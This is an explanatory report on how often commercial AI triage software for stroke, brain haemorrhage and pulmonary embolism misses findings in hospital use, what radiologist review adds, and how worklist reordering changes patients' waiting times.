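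Some of the software's misses would do the patient little harm under current practice. Missing a clot in the dominant M2 branch or the basilar artery could mean the patient doesn't get a thrombectomy, though a clot-dissolving drug may still be an option. Each positive trial of thrombectomy in smaller arteries makes a missed clot there more harmful, even if the software's error rate doesn't change.

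### Who finds the 13 missed clots

Today the radiologist, or a stroke neurologist who has already opened the CTA and examined the patient, has to find the blocked arteries that the software misses. If a woman can't speak or lift her right arm and the plain CT shows no bleeding, no one should conclude from the lack of an alert that her arteries are open.

*CATalyze-AI* (2026) evaluated an AI triage tool in a network where smaller hospitals refer patients to a larger one. Of 54 patients whose CTA the software rated as unlikely to show an LVO, 14 (26%) had a thrombectomy anyway. A hospital that followed the software's negative results would have denied them the procedure. The 26% is not a miss rate for ordinary suspected strokes, because the study had as many patients with high-probability results as with low-probability ones.

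Doctors miss clots too. *Diagnosis of Ischemic Stroke* cites a study in which the first reading of the CTA missed 20% of LVOs. Non-radiologists missed more than radiologists, and both missed M2 clots more often than larger ones. *Utility of automated CT perfusion software in acute ischemic stroke* cites another study in which the miss rate was about 30% for blockages inside the skull.

People also have trouble finding the type of carotid clot that CINA LVO never found. *Endovascular thrombectomy for subterminal internal carotid artery occlusions* reviewed the original radiology reports of patients in a national thrombectomy registry. For clots just below the carotid fork, 16 of 42 reports (38%) did not mention the blockage inside the skull. General radiologists wrote most of the reports, and neuroradiologists wrote only seven. These patients still had a thrombectomy, so someone found the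 clot after the report or without it. Patients whose clots nobody found would not be in the registry, so the true miss rate may be higher.

At these rates, a first human reading would miss 20 of the 100 LVOs in the worked example, and the software would miss 13. The studies used different patients and different definitions of an LVO, so this doesn't show that the software reads better than a radiologist. If a doctor also read every scan and missed 20% of the 13 LVOs that the software missed, two or three patients in 1,000 would go undetected. But doctors and software struggle with the same small arteries, so the doctor would probably miss a larger share of those 13 than of LVOs in general. At a 50% miss rate, six or seven patients would go undetected, about half as many as with the software alone.

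A hospital that replaced its radiologist with a stroke neurologist would keep most of this protection, but probably not all, because non-radiologists have a higher miss rate. If nobody looked at unflagged scans, all 13 clots would be missed, along with the clots in arteries the product doesn't cover.

### Manufacturers' figures and hospital results

CINA LVO had lower sensitivity in later tests than in its early validation study. That study excluded 28 of its 406 scans, mostly because they were the wrong type of scan or had too little dye. In the other 378, the software missed three of 156 LVOs, a sensitivity of 98%. Susanti and colleagues list its sensitivity as 76% at the US hospital and 54% in Sweden. Differences in clot location probably explain much of the drop, since many of the Swedish patients had clots in M2.

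An FDA-funded study by Kunst and colleagues, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (2023), checked two cleared products against the figures in their own instructions for use, on consecutive suspected strokes at two US centres. The American College of Radiology (2023), some of whose members took part, summarised the results. In the internal carotid artery and M1, sensitivity was similar to what the manufacturers had reported. It was lower in M2 and in the other smaller arteries. So the manufacturers' figures were accurate for the clots they mostly described, but a stroke team could easily take them as covering every clot. (The FDA had already written to hospitals in 2022 to remind them that the alerts are not diagnoses.)

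The two products in that study also failed to interpret quite a few scans, which accuracy figures usually leave out. *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke* reports that 123 of 668 CTAs uploaded to e-CTA, made by Brainomix, failed at the first attempt, nearly all because the upload did not work. The software and the experts agreed on whether there was an LVO, and on which side, in 69% of the 545 that went through. Counting the failures as disagreements lowers this to 57%. These were research uploads, so a live hospital connection might fail less often.

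A more recent review of four products by Dorochowicz and colleagues confirms the pattern that Kunst and colleagues and the Mount Sinai researchers found. It reports sensitivities of 78% to 97% for LVOs in the internal carotid artery and M1, near the start of the brain's blood supply, and lower, more variable sensitivities farther along. In the one direct comparison it describes, Aidoc detected 78% of LVOs and RapidAI detected 74%, but the 50 patients were too few to reveal a moderate difference between the programs.

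RapidAI has reported better detection of clots in M2, M3 and the back of the brain since 2024. Dorochowicz and colleagues advise caution until large independent studies confirm this, because the evidence comes mainly from the company's own material. The claim is plausible, since developers can train a program on more small clots, but both products still missed most M2 clots in South Korean patients scanned as late as February 2025. In *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Aziz (2025) complains of a "surprising lack of information" about how these programs perform in unbiased, real-world use. Hospitals update their software faster than researchers publish, so a buyer in 2026 often has to judge a new version by tests of an old one.

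### Bleeding on the plain head CT

Three studies compared software that detects brain haemorrhage on plain CT with the hospital's own readers.

| Setting | Scans | Software sensitivity | Human sensitivity | Software specificity | Human specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, emergency department | 2,153 | 84.0% | 96.4% | 94.4% | 99.6% |
| Würzburg, all adult head CTs | 2,960 | 93.6% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
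| After thrombectomy | 495 | 95.9% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 96.3% |

*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared Aidoc's program with residents in Geneva, the radiologists in training who gave the first reading around the clock. Of 331 haemorrhages, the software missed 53 and the residents missed 12. The software had the most trouble detecting thin layers of blood against the membranes that divide the brain, and older blood, which looks less white on CT.

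The Geneva study judged the software and the residents against the senior radiologist's final report. The senior radiologist had checked the resident's draft but never saw the software's result, which favours the residents in the comparison. The study also used version 1.0 of the program. But at other hospitals, the sensitivity of Aidoc's haemorrhage software has ranged from 68% to 92%, so Geneva's 84% is not unusual.

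For stroke, the relevant patients are the 761 whom doctors scanned because they suspected a blocked artery. About 68 of them had a haemorrhage. The software missed four and the residents missed two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software also flagged 37 patients who had no bleeding, while the residents flagged none. Those 37 false alarms could have delayed or prevented clot-dissolving treatment, and the four missed haemorrhages could have led doctors to give the drug to a bleeding patient.

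Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, found a much smaller gap in Würzburg with a Siemens Healthineers prototype. The software missed 20 of 314 haemorrhages and the original radiology reports missed 15. A second radiologist reviewed only the scans where the software and the report disagreed. Scans with a haemorrhage that both missed were therefore counted as normal, so both sensitivities are probably slightly too high.

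Tombach and colleagues also compared the prototype with its predecessor on 996 of the scans. The newer version found 91 of 103 haemorrhages, up from 80, but its false alarms doubled from 22 to 44. Some of the improvement in Würzburg may therefore have come from a greater tendency to flag scans.

In *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*, the software missed eight of 197 haemorrhages in scans taken after thrombectomy, and the routine reports missed 16. The software raised 46 false alarms, compared with 11 in the reports. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, three programs in routine use for more than 15 months found between 93% and 97% of haemorrhages. The most sensitive of them raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the scans without a haemorrhage.

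The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, a systematic review from June 2026, rates the certainty of the evidence as low, mainly because of how researchers selected patients and how much the programs and tests differed. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found lower accuracy in prospective studies than in retrospective ones.

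The software caught some haemorrhages that doctors missed. The Geneva program flagged six of the 12 that the residents missed, and the Würzburg prototype found 12 that were missing from the original reports. A resident and the software together would have missed only six of the 331 Geneva haemorrhages if someone had checked every flag, including the 101 false ones.

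## Error rates of pulmonary embolism software

The best evidence on how many pulmonary embolisms the software misses in ordinary use comes from Northwell Health, a New York hospital system. Its researchers reviewed 32,501 CTPA scans that Aidoc's software had analysed, and published the results this year in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the software agreed with the radiologists on 97.8% of the scans but missed 15% of the confirmed embolisms.

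### How Northwell checked the software

Northwell ran the software routinely on its CTPAs from September 2021 to February 2023, and radiologists read every scan with the software's result available. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes the method from an earlier conference presentation. Northwell's report templates have a required field for whether the patient has a pulmonary embolism. The researchers used a text-analysis program to find reports whose text contradicted this field, then compared the field with the software's result. When the radiologist and the software disagreed, expert chest radiologists decided which was right, and the hospital amended the patient's report if necessary.

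The radiologist agreed with the software on 93.75% of the scans it flagged for a clot and 98.18% of the scans it didn't flag. When they disagreed, the experts sided with the radiologist 88.7% of the time. The rate was 89.8% when only the radiologist had reported a clot and 85.6% when only the software had.

RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists, reports that only the radiologist found 483 of the embolisms. The other counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages and may be off by a few scans.

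| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 2,700 | 180 (experts confirmed 26) | 2,880 |
| Software did not flag | 538 (experts confirmed 483) | 29,083 | 29,621 |
| Total | 3,238 | 29,263 | 32,501 |

### Why high concordance hides the misses

In 29,083 of the 31,783 agreements behind the 97.8% figure, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot. A program that never flagged anything would have reached 90% agreement. On the 3,418 scans where the radiologist, the software or both reported a clot, the two agreed 79% of the time.

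At Northwell, the software flagged 2,726 of about 3,209 confirmed embolisms, a sensitivity of 85%. Its specificity, the share of scans without an embolism that it correctly left unflagged, was about 99.5%, with 154 confirmed false alarms among more than 29,000 such scans. About 95% of the alerts were right, and one in every 61 unflagged scans showed a clot that a radiologist then found.

Carey reports that 7% of the CTPAs from Northwell's emergency departments were positive. At that rate, 1,000 emergency scans include 70 patients with a clot, and software with 85% sensitivity would miss ten or eleven of them.

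In Aidoc's test for the FDA, the software had a sensitivity of 94.4% at its default threshold. Northwell's figures look closer to those for the strictest threshold in that test. The difference might come from a stricter threshold, an older version of the program (the Northwell scans date from 2021 to 2023), or poor-quality scans, which Aidoc left out of its test.

### What the radiologist adds

Among 1,000 patients with a confirmed pulmonary embolism, the software alone would miss about 150. Iversen quotes Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who directs artificial intelligence at Northwell's medical school, as saying that radiologists who could see the software's result had a sensitivity of 99.2%. At that rate, they would miss about eight of the 1,000, about 95% fewer than the software alone.

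Radiologists caught all 150 of the clots counted as software misses, because the researchers only knew about a miss if a radiologist had reported the clot. In eight other patients, the software flagged a clot that the radiologist dismissed, and the experts later agreed with the software. A hospital could catch most of these by having a second radiologist check each dismissed alert. At Northwell, that would have added only about 180 readings in 17 months.

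The figure of eight may be too low. In the conference version of the study, the experts sided with the software in 23% of disagreements, about twice the share in the published version. Carey reports that in the conference version, 3% of embolisms were counted as found only by the software and 12.5% only by the radiologist. On those figures, of every 1,000 patients with an embolism, the software misses 125 and the radiologist 30. The scans were the same in both versions, so the experts presumably revised some of their verdicts. In both versions, the radiologist prevents most of the misses.

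Goldberg-Stein told Carey that this was not a study of diagnostic accuracy. The radiologists had seen the software's answer, so the 99.2% does not measure how well they would have done without it.

The software's miss rate was very similar at a second American hospital system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 62,915 CTPAs that radiologists read after the system installed an FDA-cleared program. The software and the radiologists agreed on 96.7% of the scans. Both reported an embolism on 8.9% of scans and only the radiologist did on 1.6%, so the software failed to flag about 15% of the embolisms that radiologists diagnosed. Only the software reported an embolism on another 1.7%.

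Nobody adjudicated these disagreements, so the radiologist may have been wrong in some of the 1.6%. Some patients had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed an embolism on the first scan and the software had not, both found no clot on 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

In this system, radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive results in the first year and about 12% in the second. They had either learned when to trust the software or become less willing to contradict it, and both changes would raise concordance. The share of scans on which they diagnosed an embolism barely changed, from 10.11% before the software to 10.25% after.

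### Clots that everyone missed

Northwell's experts reviewed only the scans on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, so the totals leave out anything both missed, as in the Würzburg haemorrhage study. Both sensitivities, 85% and 99.2%, are therefore upper limits. The experts also didn't check the 2,700 scans on which both reported a clot, although radiologists sometimes diagnose embolisms that aren't there.

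*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* used the same shortcut and got the opposite ranking. Of its 3,316 patients with suspected embolism, 717 had one. The software missed 23 of these and the radiologists missed 60, for sensitivities of 96.8% and 91.6%. The software also raised two false alarms, compared with the radiologists' nine. The title suggests that the software analysed the scans in a batch afterwards, so the radiologists presumably wrote their reports without its help. At Northwell, radiologists who overlooked a clot often had an alert to help them correct the mistake. Comparing the two studies gives some idea of how much the software contributed to the 99.2%.

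The batch study also allows a rough estimate of how many embolisms both the software and the radiologists missed. The radiologists overlooked 60 of the roughly 693 embolisms that the software found, or 8.7%. If they overlooked the same share of those the software missed, then the software's 23 known misses are about 91% of its true total, and only about two more went undetected.

But that calculation assumes that the software and the radiologists make mistakes independently. As with strokes, both tend to miss clots in the smallest arteries. If the radiologists overlooked half of the clots that the software missed, 23 more patients had an undetected embolism, and the sensitivities fall to about 94% for the software and 89% for the radiologists. The same calculation would be meaningless for Northwell, because its radiologists had already seen the software's result.

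Rereading scans that everyone called normal is the only way to find the clots they missed. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* describes a planned British study of Aidoc's software in which expert chest radiologists will review a sample of positive and negative scans. The study will also compare scans from the year before the hospital introduced the software with scans from the year after, which should show how radiologists perform without it.

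### Results from other products

Two Chinese studies this year tested software from United Imaging Intelligence, a Shanghai company. Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, used scans from 600 patients at three hospitals in Xinjiang. One of the researchers works for the company. Radiologists with more than five years' experience read each scan without the software, then again with its findings. Three senior radiologists decided the correct answer. The totals below combine the results from the three hospitals.

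| Reader | Embolisms missed (of 271) | False alarms (of 329) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 52 | 63 | 81% | 81% |
| Radiologist alone | 30 | 31 | 89% | 91% |
| Radiologist with software | 12 | 31 | 96% | 91% |

The software helped radiologists find 18 more embolisms without adding to their false alarms. Some of the gain may come from reading the scan twice. The paper's summary gives much lower error totals (43 for the software, 29 for the radiologists and seven for both together), which don't match the rates it reports for each hospital. In both sets of figures, the software alone made the most errors and the two together made the fewest.

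In this collection, 45% of patients had a clot, a much higher share than in an emergency department. If 5% of 1,000 patients had a clot, software with these error rates would find 40 of the 50 and raise about 180 false alarms. A hospital that treated every alert without radiologist review would give blood thinners to more than four patients without a clot for each patient with one. Northwell's version of Aidoc's program would raise about five false alarms in the same 1,000 patients, so one product's published figures don't transfer to another.

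Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*, counted individual clots instead of patients. All 50 patients, from a hospital in Wuhan, had an embolism, so the study can't measure how often the software flags a patient without one. Senior radiologists identified 434 clots. The software found 91% of them, including all 23 in the main artery and its left and right branches. It found 86% of the clots in the smallest vessels.

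The researchers randomly assigned half of the patients to doctors working alone and half to doctors using the software:

- Junior doctors found 64% of the clots alone and 76% with the software.
- Doctors with five years' experience in chest CT found 81% alone and 92% with it.

The junior doctors did worse using the software than the software did alone, although the patients weren't exactly the same. They apparently overlooked or rejected many of its correct marks. "Radiologist review" covers a wide range of skill, and a tired trainee at night may not catch as many of the software's misses as Northwell's staff did.

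A missed clot matters less in this study than in Northwell's. The patients averaged nearly nine clots each, and finding one usually leads to the same treatment as finding them all.

Zhang and colleagues examined 38 clots that the software missed. In 12 cases the artery was completely blocked and no dye reached the stretch beyond. A program that looks for a dark gap in a bright vessel probably works less well when the whole vessel is dark. Nine of the missed clots were partial blockages in small outlying arteries, seven crossed a fork, and five were thin layers along the vessel wall that showed up better from another angle. Tudi and colleagues also found that the most common misses were thin clots stuck to the wall near a fork. Nine of the 16 false alarms in the Wuhan study were at forks in small arteries, and the rest came from features that commonly resemble clots.

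### Clots found by chance

Incidental clots, which appear on scans ordered for another reason, are easy to overlook because the radiologist isn't looking for them and the dye isn't timed for the lung arteries.

Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, tested Aidoc's software for incidental pulmonary embolism on scans from 5,042 patients at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. The software flagged 93 scans, and consultant radiologists confirmed a clot on 81 of them. Eleven of those clots were missing from the original reports. The software's reported sensitivity was 96.4%.

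The radiologists checked all of the flagged scans and found 81 clots. They checked only 106 usable scans from the roughly 4,950 that the software had not flagged, and found three more. The 96.4% sensitivity is 81 divided by 84, which counts all the other unflagged scans as clear. If those scans had clots at the same rate as the sample, the software missed about 140 in total, and its sensitivity was about 37%.

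Three clots are too few for a reliable estimate of the number missed, which could be anywhere from about 30 to 400. Other studies have found incidental clots in 1.3% to 2.6% of such patients, and 140 misses would put the rate above 4%, so the true number is probably towards the low end. Two of the three missed cases were also unusual, an old scar-like web in an artery and a tumour that had grown into an artery. But even with 30 misses, the sensitivity would be about 73%. Ambrogio and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the misses, and say they did not have enough staff to reread everything.

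Sensitivity was much lower in routine use at a hospital in Dublin. O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, compared a four-month period before the hospital installed Aidoc's software with the same four months a year later. In the second period, radiologists reported 32 incidental clots on scans that the software had analysed, and the software had flagged 21 of them, a sensitivity of 65.6%. It caught all seven fresh clots in the larger arteries.

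At this hospital, the software did not analyse 21.3% of scans done for reasons other than suspected pulmonary embolism, mostly because of a routing problem that the hospital fixed near the end of the study. Three more patients with clots were among those scans, and counting them lowers the sensitivity to 60%. The software analysed 97% of the hospital's CTPAs.

Yet the hospital found incidental embolism in 0.63% of scans with the software, up from 0.35% without it. Nearly all of the increase was in the segmental arteries, where the count rose from four to 23. Better detection by the software may explain some of the increase, but O'Herlihy and colleagues suggest that having the software also made radiologists look harder.

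Software seems to help radiologists more with incidental clots than with suspected ones. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reports a prospective study in which radiologists' sensitivity for incidental embolism was 16% higher with Aidoc's software. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* describes a prospective study of CTPAs in which the software did not improve radiologists' accuracy or reduce their misses. A radiologist reading a CTPA is already checking every artery for clots.

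### The dispute over the smallest clots

The lung arteries branch from a main trunk into lobar, segmental and then subsegmental arteries. Clots confined to the subsegmental arteries make up 10% to 15% of pulmonary embolisms, according to *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation For low-risk patiEnts with isolated SubSegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, the protocol for the randomised SAFE-SSPE trial.

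Subsegmental clots make up a disproportionate share of the mistakes. In the batch study, 16 of the software's 23 misses were subsegmental and the other seven were segmental. The radiologists missed 46 subsegmental clots, but also two in the central or lobar arteries, where a clot is most dangerous. RT reports that agreement at Northwell was highest for fresh clots in the central arteries. The 150 misses in 1,000 patients would be much less worrying if doctors could safely ignore most of them.

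Some pulmonary embolisms may not need treatment. Diagnoses of pulmonary embolism rose by 80% between 1998 and 2006, as scanners improved, while deaths from it stayed level or fell. If the extra clots had been dangerous, treating them should have saved lives. Many may not be clots at all. The trial protocol cites a study in which other tests confirmed as few as 25% of the subsegmental embolisms that CTPA seemed to show, and reports that radiologists agree only fairly well on which ones are real. Treatment also carries a risk, since up to 5% of patients who take blood thinners have a major bleed within 90 days.

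The best evidence against ignoring subsegmental clots comes from a study of 266 patients who had them but had no clots in the large leg veins and took no anticoagulants. *Preferences Among Expert Physicians in Areas of Uncertainty in Venous Thromboembolism Management* reports that eight of the patients (3.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.6% to 6.1%) had another clot within 90 days, and none died of it. The rate was higher than the researchers had expected, and higher still in patients with several subsegmental clots. McKenna, a medical news editor, notes that the study excluded high-risk patients and that no central panel confirmed the diagnoses at enrolment. If some of the 266 never had a clot, the risk for those who did was higher than 3.1%.

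R V, Machur and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging Pulmonary Embolism in the Era of Subsegmental Clots*, argue that the balance of benefit and harm is unclear for low-risk patients. They cite observational data in which few patients had another clot soon afterwards, about as few as after larger embolisms. But most such patients take blood thinners, so the drugs may explain the low rate.

O'Herlihy and colleagues cite a study of incidental clots in cancer patients, in which radiologists had failed to report 72% of the clots that researchers later found with the help of AI. Most of the unreported clots shrank or disappeared without treatment, but in almost a quarter of the patients, the clot grew or a new one appeared. Ignoring a small clot in someone with cancer is therefore not safe enough, even though it often does no harm.

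Doctors treat nearly every clot that a report mentions. Rouleau, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of and Eligibility for Surveillance Without Anticoagulation*, studied 666 outpatients with subsegmental embolism in the five years after an American guideline made monitoring without blood thinners an option. One patient was monitored that way, although 35 met the researchers' criteria. In Dublin, doctors immediately changed treatment for 77% of patients with an incidental clot, usually by starting or increasing a blood thinner. The share of reports recommending a confirmatory CTPA rose from 29% to 57% after the software was introduced, though with so few patients this could be chance.

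Software that finds more subsegmental clots will therefore lead to more people taking blood thinners, and nobody yet knows whether they will be better off. The SAFE-SSPE trial, which randomly assigns low-risk patients to a blood thinner or a placebo, should help answer this. DataLookout's *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients With Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, a copy of the public trial record, still listed it as recruiting in May 2026, six years after it began.

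In a hospital without radiologists, software set to a low threshold would miss almost no clots, but it would also flag more doubtful specks in small arteries, which an emergency doctor would have to treat or ignore. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome* considers monitoring without drugs defensible only for a single subsegmental clot that an expert has confirmed on the images, in a patient with clear leg veins, no active cancer, enough heart and lung reserve and reliable follow-up. Without an expert to read the scan, the clot can't be confirmed, so the patient doesn't meet these conditions.

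## Effects on reading order, treatment time and patient outcomes

In a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan, triage software mainly changes how long each patient waits. It doesn't make the radiologist read faster, so the time it saves flagged patients is added to the waits of other patients on the worklist.

### The worklist as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can predict the size of these gains and losses. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, use it to model hospitals that run several triage programs at once. All four researchers work at the FDA. The simplest version has one radiologist and scans that arrive at random. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand, then reads any flagged scans, then reads the rest in order of arrival. Three quantities determine the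 waits:

- r is the radiologist's total load, the share of the time spent reading.
- f is the part of that load that comes from flagged scans.
- R is the mean remaining work on the current scan when a new one arrives, counting zero if the radiologist is idle.

A new flagged scan waits an average time R for the radiologist to finish the current scan, then waits while the radiologist reads the flagged scans ahead of it. A longer average flagged wait means more flagged scans have piled up, and reading them takes f times that wait on average. The average flagged wait is therefore R plus f times itself, or R ÷ (1 − f).

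An unflagged scan waits for the scans ahead of it and for flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. Its wait is R ÷ ((1 − f)(1 − r)), compared with R ÷ (1 − r) for every scan without triage.

Suppose five scans arrive each hour and reading times are exponentially distributed (many short, a few very long) with a mean of ten minutes. The radiologist reads for 50 minutes in every hour, so r is 5/6. An exponential reading has ten minutes left on average, however long it has already taken, so R is 5/6 of ten minutes, or 8⅓ minutes. If the software flags 20% of scans, f is 20% of 5/6, or 1/6.

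Without triage, all scans wait 50 minutes. With triage, flagged scans wait 10 minutes and unflagged scans wait 60. The average over all scans is still 50.

The same formulas show how much the result depends on how busy the radiologist is.

| Scans per hour | Wait without triage | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 min | 6 min | 11 min |
| 4 | 20 min | 8 min | 23 min |
| 5 | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min |
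| 5.5 | 110 min | 11 min | 135 min |

Triage saves a flagged patient about four minutes at three scans an hour and more than 90 minutes at five and a half scans an hour.

If the software misses a patient's clot, that patient waits with the unflagged patients. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, also from the FDA, calculate the average wait for patients with the disease as sensitivity × flagged wait + (1 − sensitivity) × unflagged wait. At five scans an hour and the 85% sensitivity that Northwell found for pulmonary embolism, the average wait falls from 50 minutes to 17.5. But the software misses about one in seven patients with clots, and they wait ten minutes longer than they would without it.

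Software that flagged 20% of scans at random would catch 20% of the clots, and patients with clots would still wait 50 minutes on average. False alarms bring real software closer to that result. If it flagged 40% of scans, flagged scans would wait 12.5 minutes and unflagged scans would wait 75.

In the model's example, closing unflagged scans without a reading would cut the wait for flagged scans from 10 minutes to 2. Interrupting the current scan for every flag would achieve the same wait and delay reports on unflagged scans by only about 2 minutes, though the model ignores any mistakes that interruptions cause. Compared with interrupting, leaving unflagged scans unread would therefore save the radiologist 40 minutes of reading in each hour but would not get flagged patients seen any sooner.

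### Conditions that no program looks for

Triage software can delay urgent patients whose condition it doesn't cover, because their scans go unflagged. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a worklist of brain scans, first with a program only for large vessel occlusion (LVO). LVO patients waited less, while patients with a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its outer lining) waited longer, though the delay was smaller than the time LVO patients saved. With a second program for subdural haemorrhage, those patients also waited less than they would have without any software, and LVO patients were barely slowed.

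Then the researchers added patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain, but no software to detect it. These patients waited considerably longer than they would have without any software. The combination is artificial, because real haemorrhage programs look for more than one type of bleeding. But a hospital that has software only for brain and lung clots makes a car-crash patient with a bleeding spleen wait longer in the same way.

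The simulation also shows a drawback to setting the alert threshold low. With 30-minute readings and a radiologist busy 80% of the time, the gain for LVO patients peaked when the software falsely flagged about 20% of scans without an LVO. Beyond that rate, their gain shrank because falsely flagged scans were read before theirs, and the delay for subdural patients rose from under 15 minutes to about 50.

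### Testing the model on 11,252 scans

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of this kind at the University of Chicago's hospital. It compared 4,694 CTPAs from before the hospital installed Aidoc's software with 6,558 from afterwards. The table gives the mean turnaround time, in minutes, for scans that showed a pulmonary embolism.

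| | Before | After | Observed saving | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends, holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The daytime saving was statistically significant, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 39 minutes. The off-hours saving was not.

In the model, the difference comes from workload. A new scan of any type arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes outside them, and a typical reading took just over six minutes. With three radiologists, each would be busy about 94% of the time during working hours and 64% at other times. Moving a scan to the front saves a lot of time at 94%, because a queue builds up, but less at 64%, because there is often no queue.

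In the model, small changes in staffing would have reversed the results. A fourth radiologist during the day would have cut the daytime saving to almost nothing. With one fewer radiologist at night and slightly more time between scans, the software would have saved nearly an hour.

This sensitivity also weakens the test. Thompson and colleagues could not measure how many radiologists were available, and the department told them it was usually three or four. The predictions in the table assume three. With four, the model's daytime prediction would have been far off, so the close match depends partly on the choice of three. The researchers also had to exclude 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because staff had entered scan times later than the report times.

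The typical patient gained less than the mean reduction in turnaround time. The median daytime turnaround fell from 35 minutes to 22, and the off-hours median rose slightly. Much of the daytime gain came from the slowest reports. Before the software, one positive scan in 40 took more than seven hours to report. Afterwards, one in 40 took more than about three hours and 20 minutes.

In Chicago, the software barely delayed the scans it didn't flag. The radiologists who read CTPAs also read chest X-rays and much else, and the published figures imply that the software flagged only about one scan in 200. Moving so few scans forward delays the others by an average of roughly ten seconds, so a scan with a clot the software missed would have waited about as long as before. The ten-minute delay in the worked example applies to a hospital whose programs flag a fifth of its scans, which becomes more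 likely as hospitals add programs for more findings.

### Why other hospitals gained less

In April 2026 Michelle Li of Yale presented a study that found no improvement with triage software. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports that it covered 484 emergency patients with severe pulmonary embolism, some from 2017 to 2019, before the hospital had the software, and some from 2020 to 2022, when it did. Turnaround was just over an hour in both periods. The time until patients received anticoagulants, clot removal or clot-dissolving drugs did not change significantly. The average hospital stay was 5.9 days in the first period and 6.1 days in the second.

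Yale's night-shift reports took about two hours, compared with half an hour by day, yet patients scanned at night had no worse scores for lasting breathlessness. Li concluded that report speed probably does not limit recovery. This may be specific to these patients, because doctors sometimes start blood thinners before the scan if they strongly suspect a large embolism, and a faster report would not get those patients treated sooner. Yale also used its own scoring system, which nobody had validated.

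An earlier study of 1,526 CTPAs at the University of Alabama found a shorter wait for positive scans but no statistically significant drop in total turnaround. AuntMinnie reports that positive scans waited 11.3 minutes for a radiologist with the software, down from 21.5. Radiologists then spent 31.9 minutes reading each scan, up from 27.7. This increase could be due to chance, but it offset about four of the ten minutes saved. Total turnaround fell from 51 minutes to 44.

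The Alabama researchers recommended that future studies build the AI into the worklist, which suggests that their radiologists had to notice an alert and choose to act on it. Batra and colleagues used a built-in system that automatically moved scans with a suspected embolism to the top of the list, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Pulmonary Embolism*. Turnaround fell by a significant 12 minutes. The queue model assumes that the radiologist always opens a flagged scan next, so a radiologist who ignores a pop-up gets none of the predicted saving.

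Thompson and colleagues also cite a Swiss study that found a saving of seven minutes, which could easily be due to chance. The estimated saving in most of these studies is between a few minutes and about twenty, so the estimates differ less than the studies' conclusions suggest. The effect can be far larger for clots found incidentally on scans done for other reasons, because those scans can wait a very long time to be read. Topff and colleagues reported that the median turnaround for these scans fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. But Savage and colleagues, who also studied incidental clots, found no significant change.

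The evidence on brain haemorrhage is similarly mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, cites a prospective study in which triage software did not shorten turnaround for haemorrhage. Radiologists probably read emergency head CTs quickly anyway, which would leave little time to save. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a more favourable study of 24,996 head CTs, in which patients without a haemorrhage spent an average of 425 minutes in the emergency department, down from 471. But the software moves those patients back in the queue, so reordering cannot explain their shorter stays, and something else in the hospital probably changed as well.

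The same doubt applies to claims about hospital stays. Petry and colleagues compared patients at one hospital before and after it installed Aidoc's software. The average stay fell from 7.9 days to 5.8 for pulmonary embolism and from 10.9 to 9.6 for brain haemorrhage. Both differences only just reached statistical significance. It's hard to see how getting a report ten or twenty minutes earlier could shorten a stay by two days, and Yale found no such reduction.

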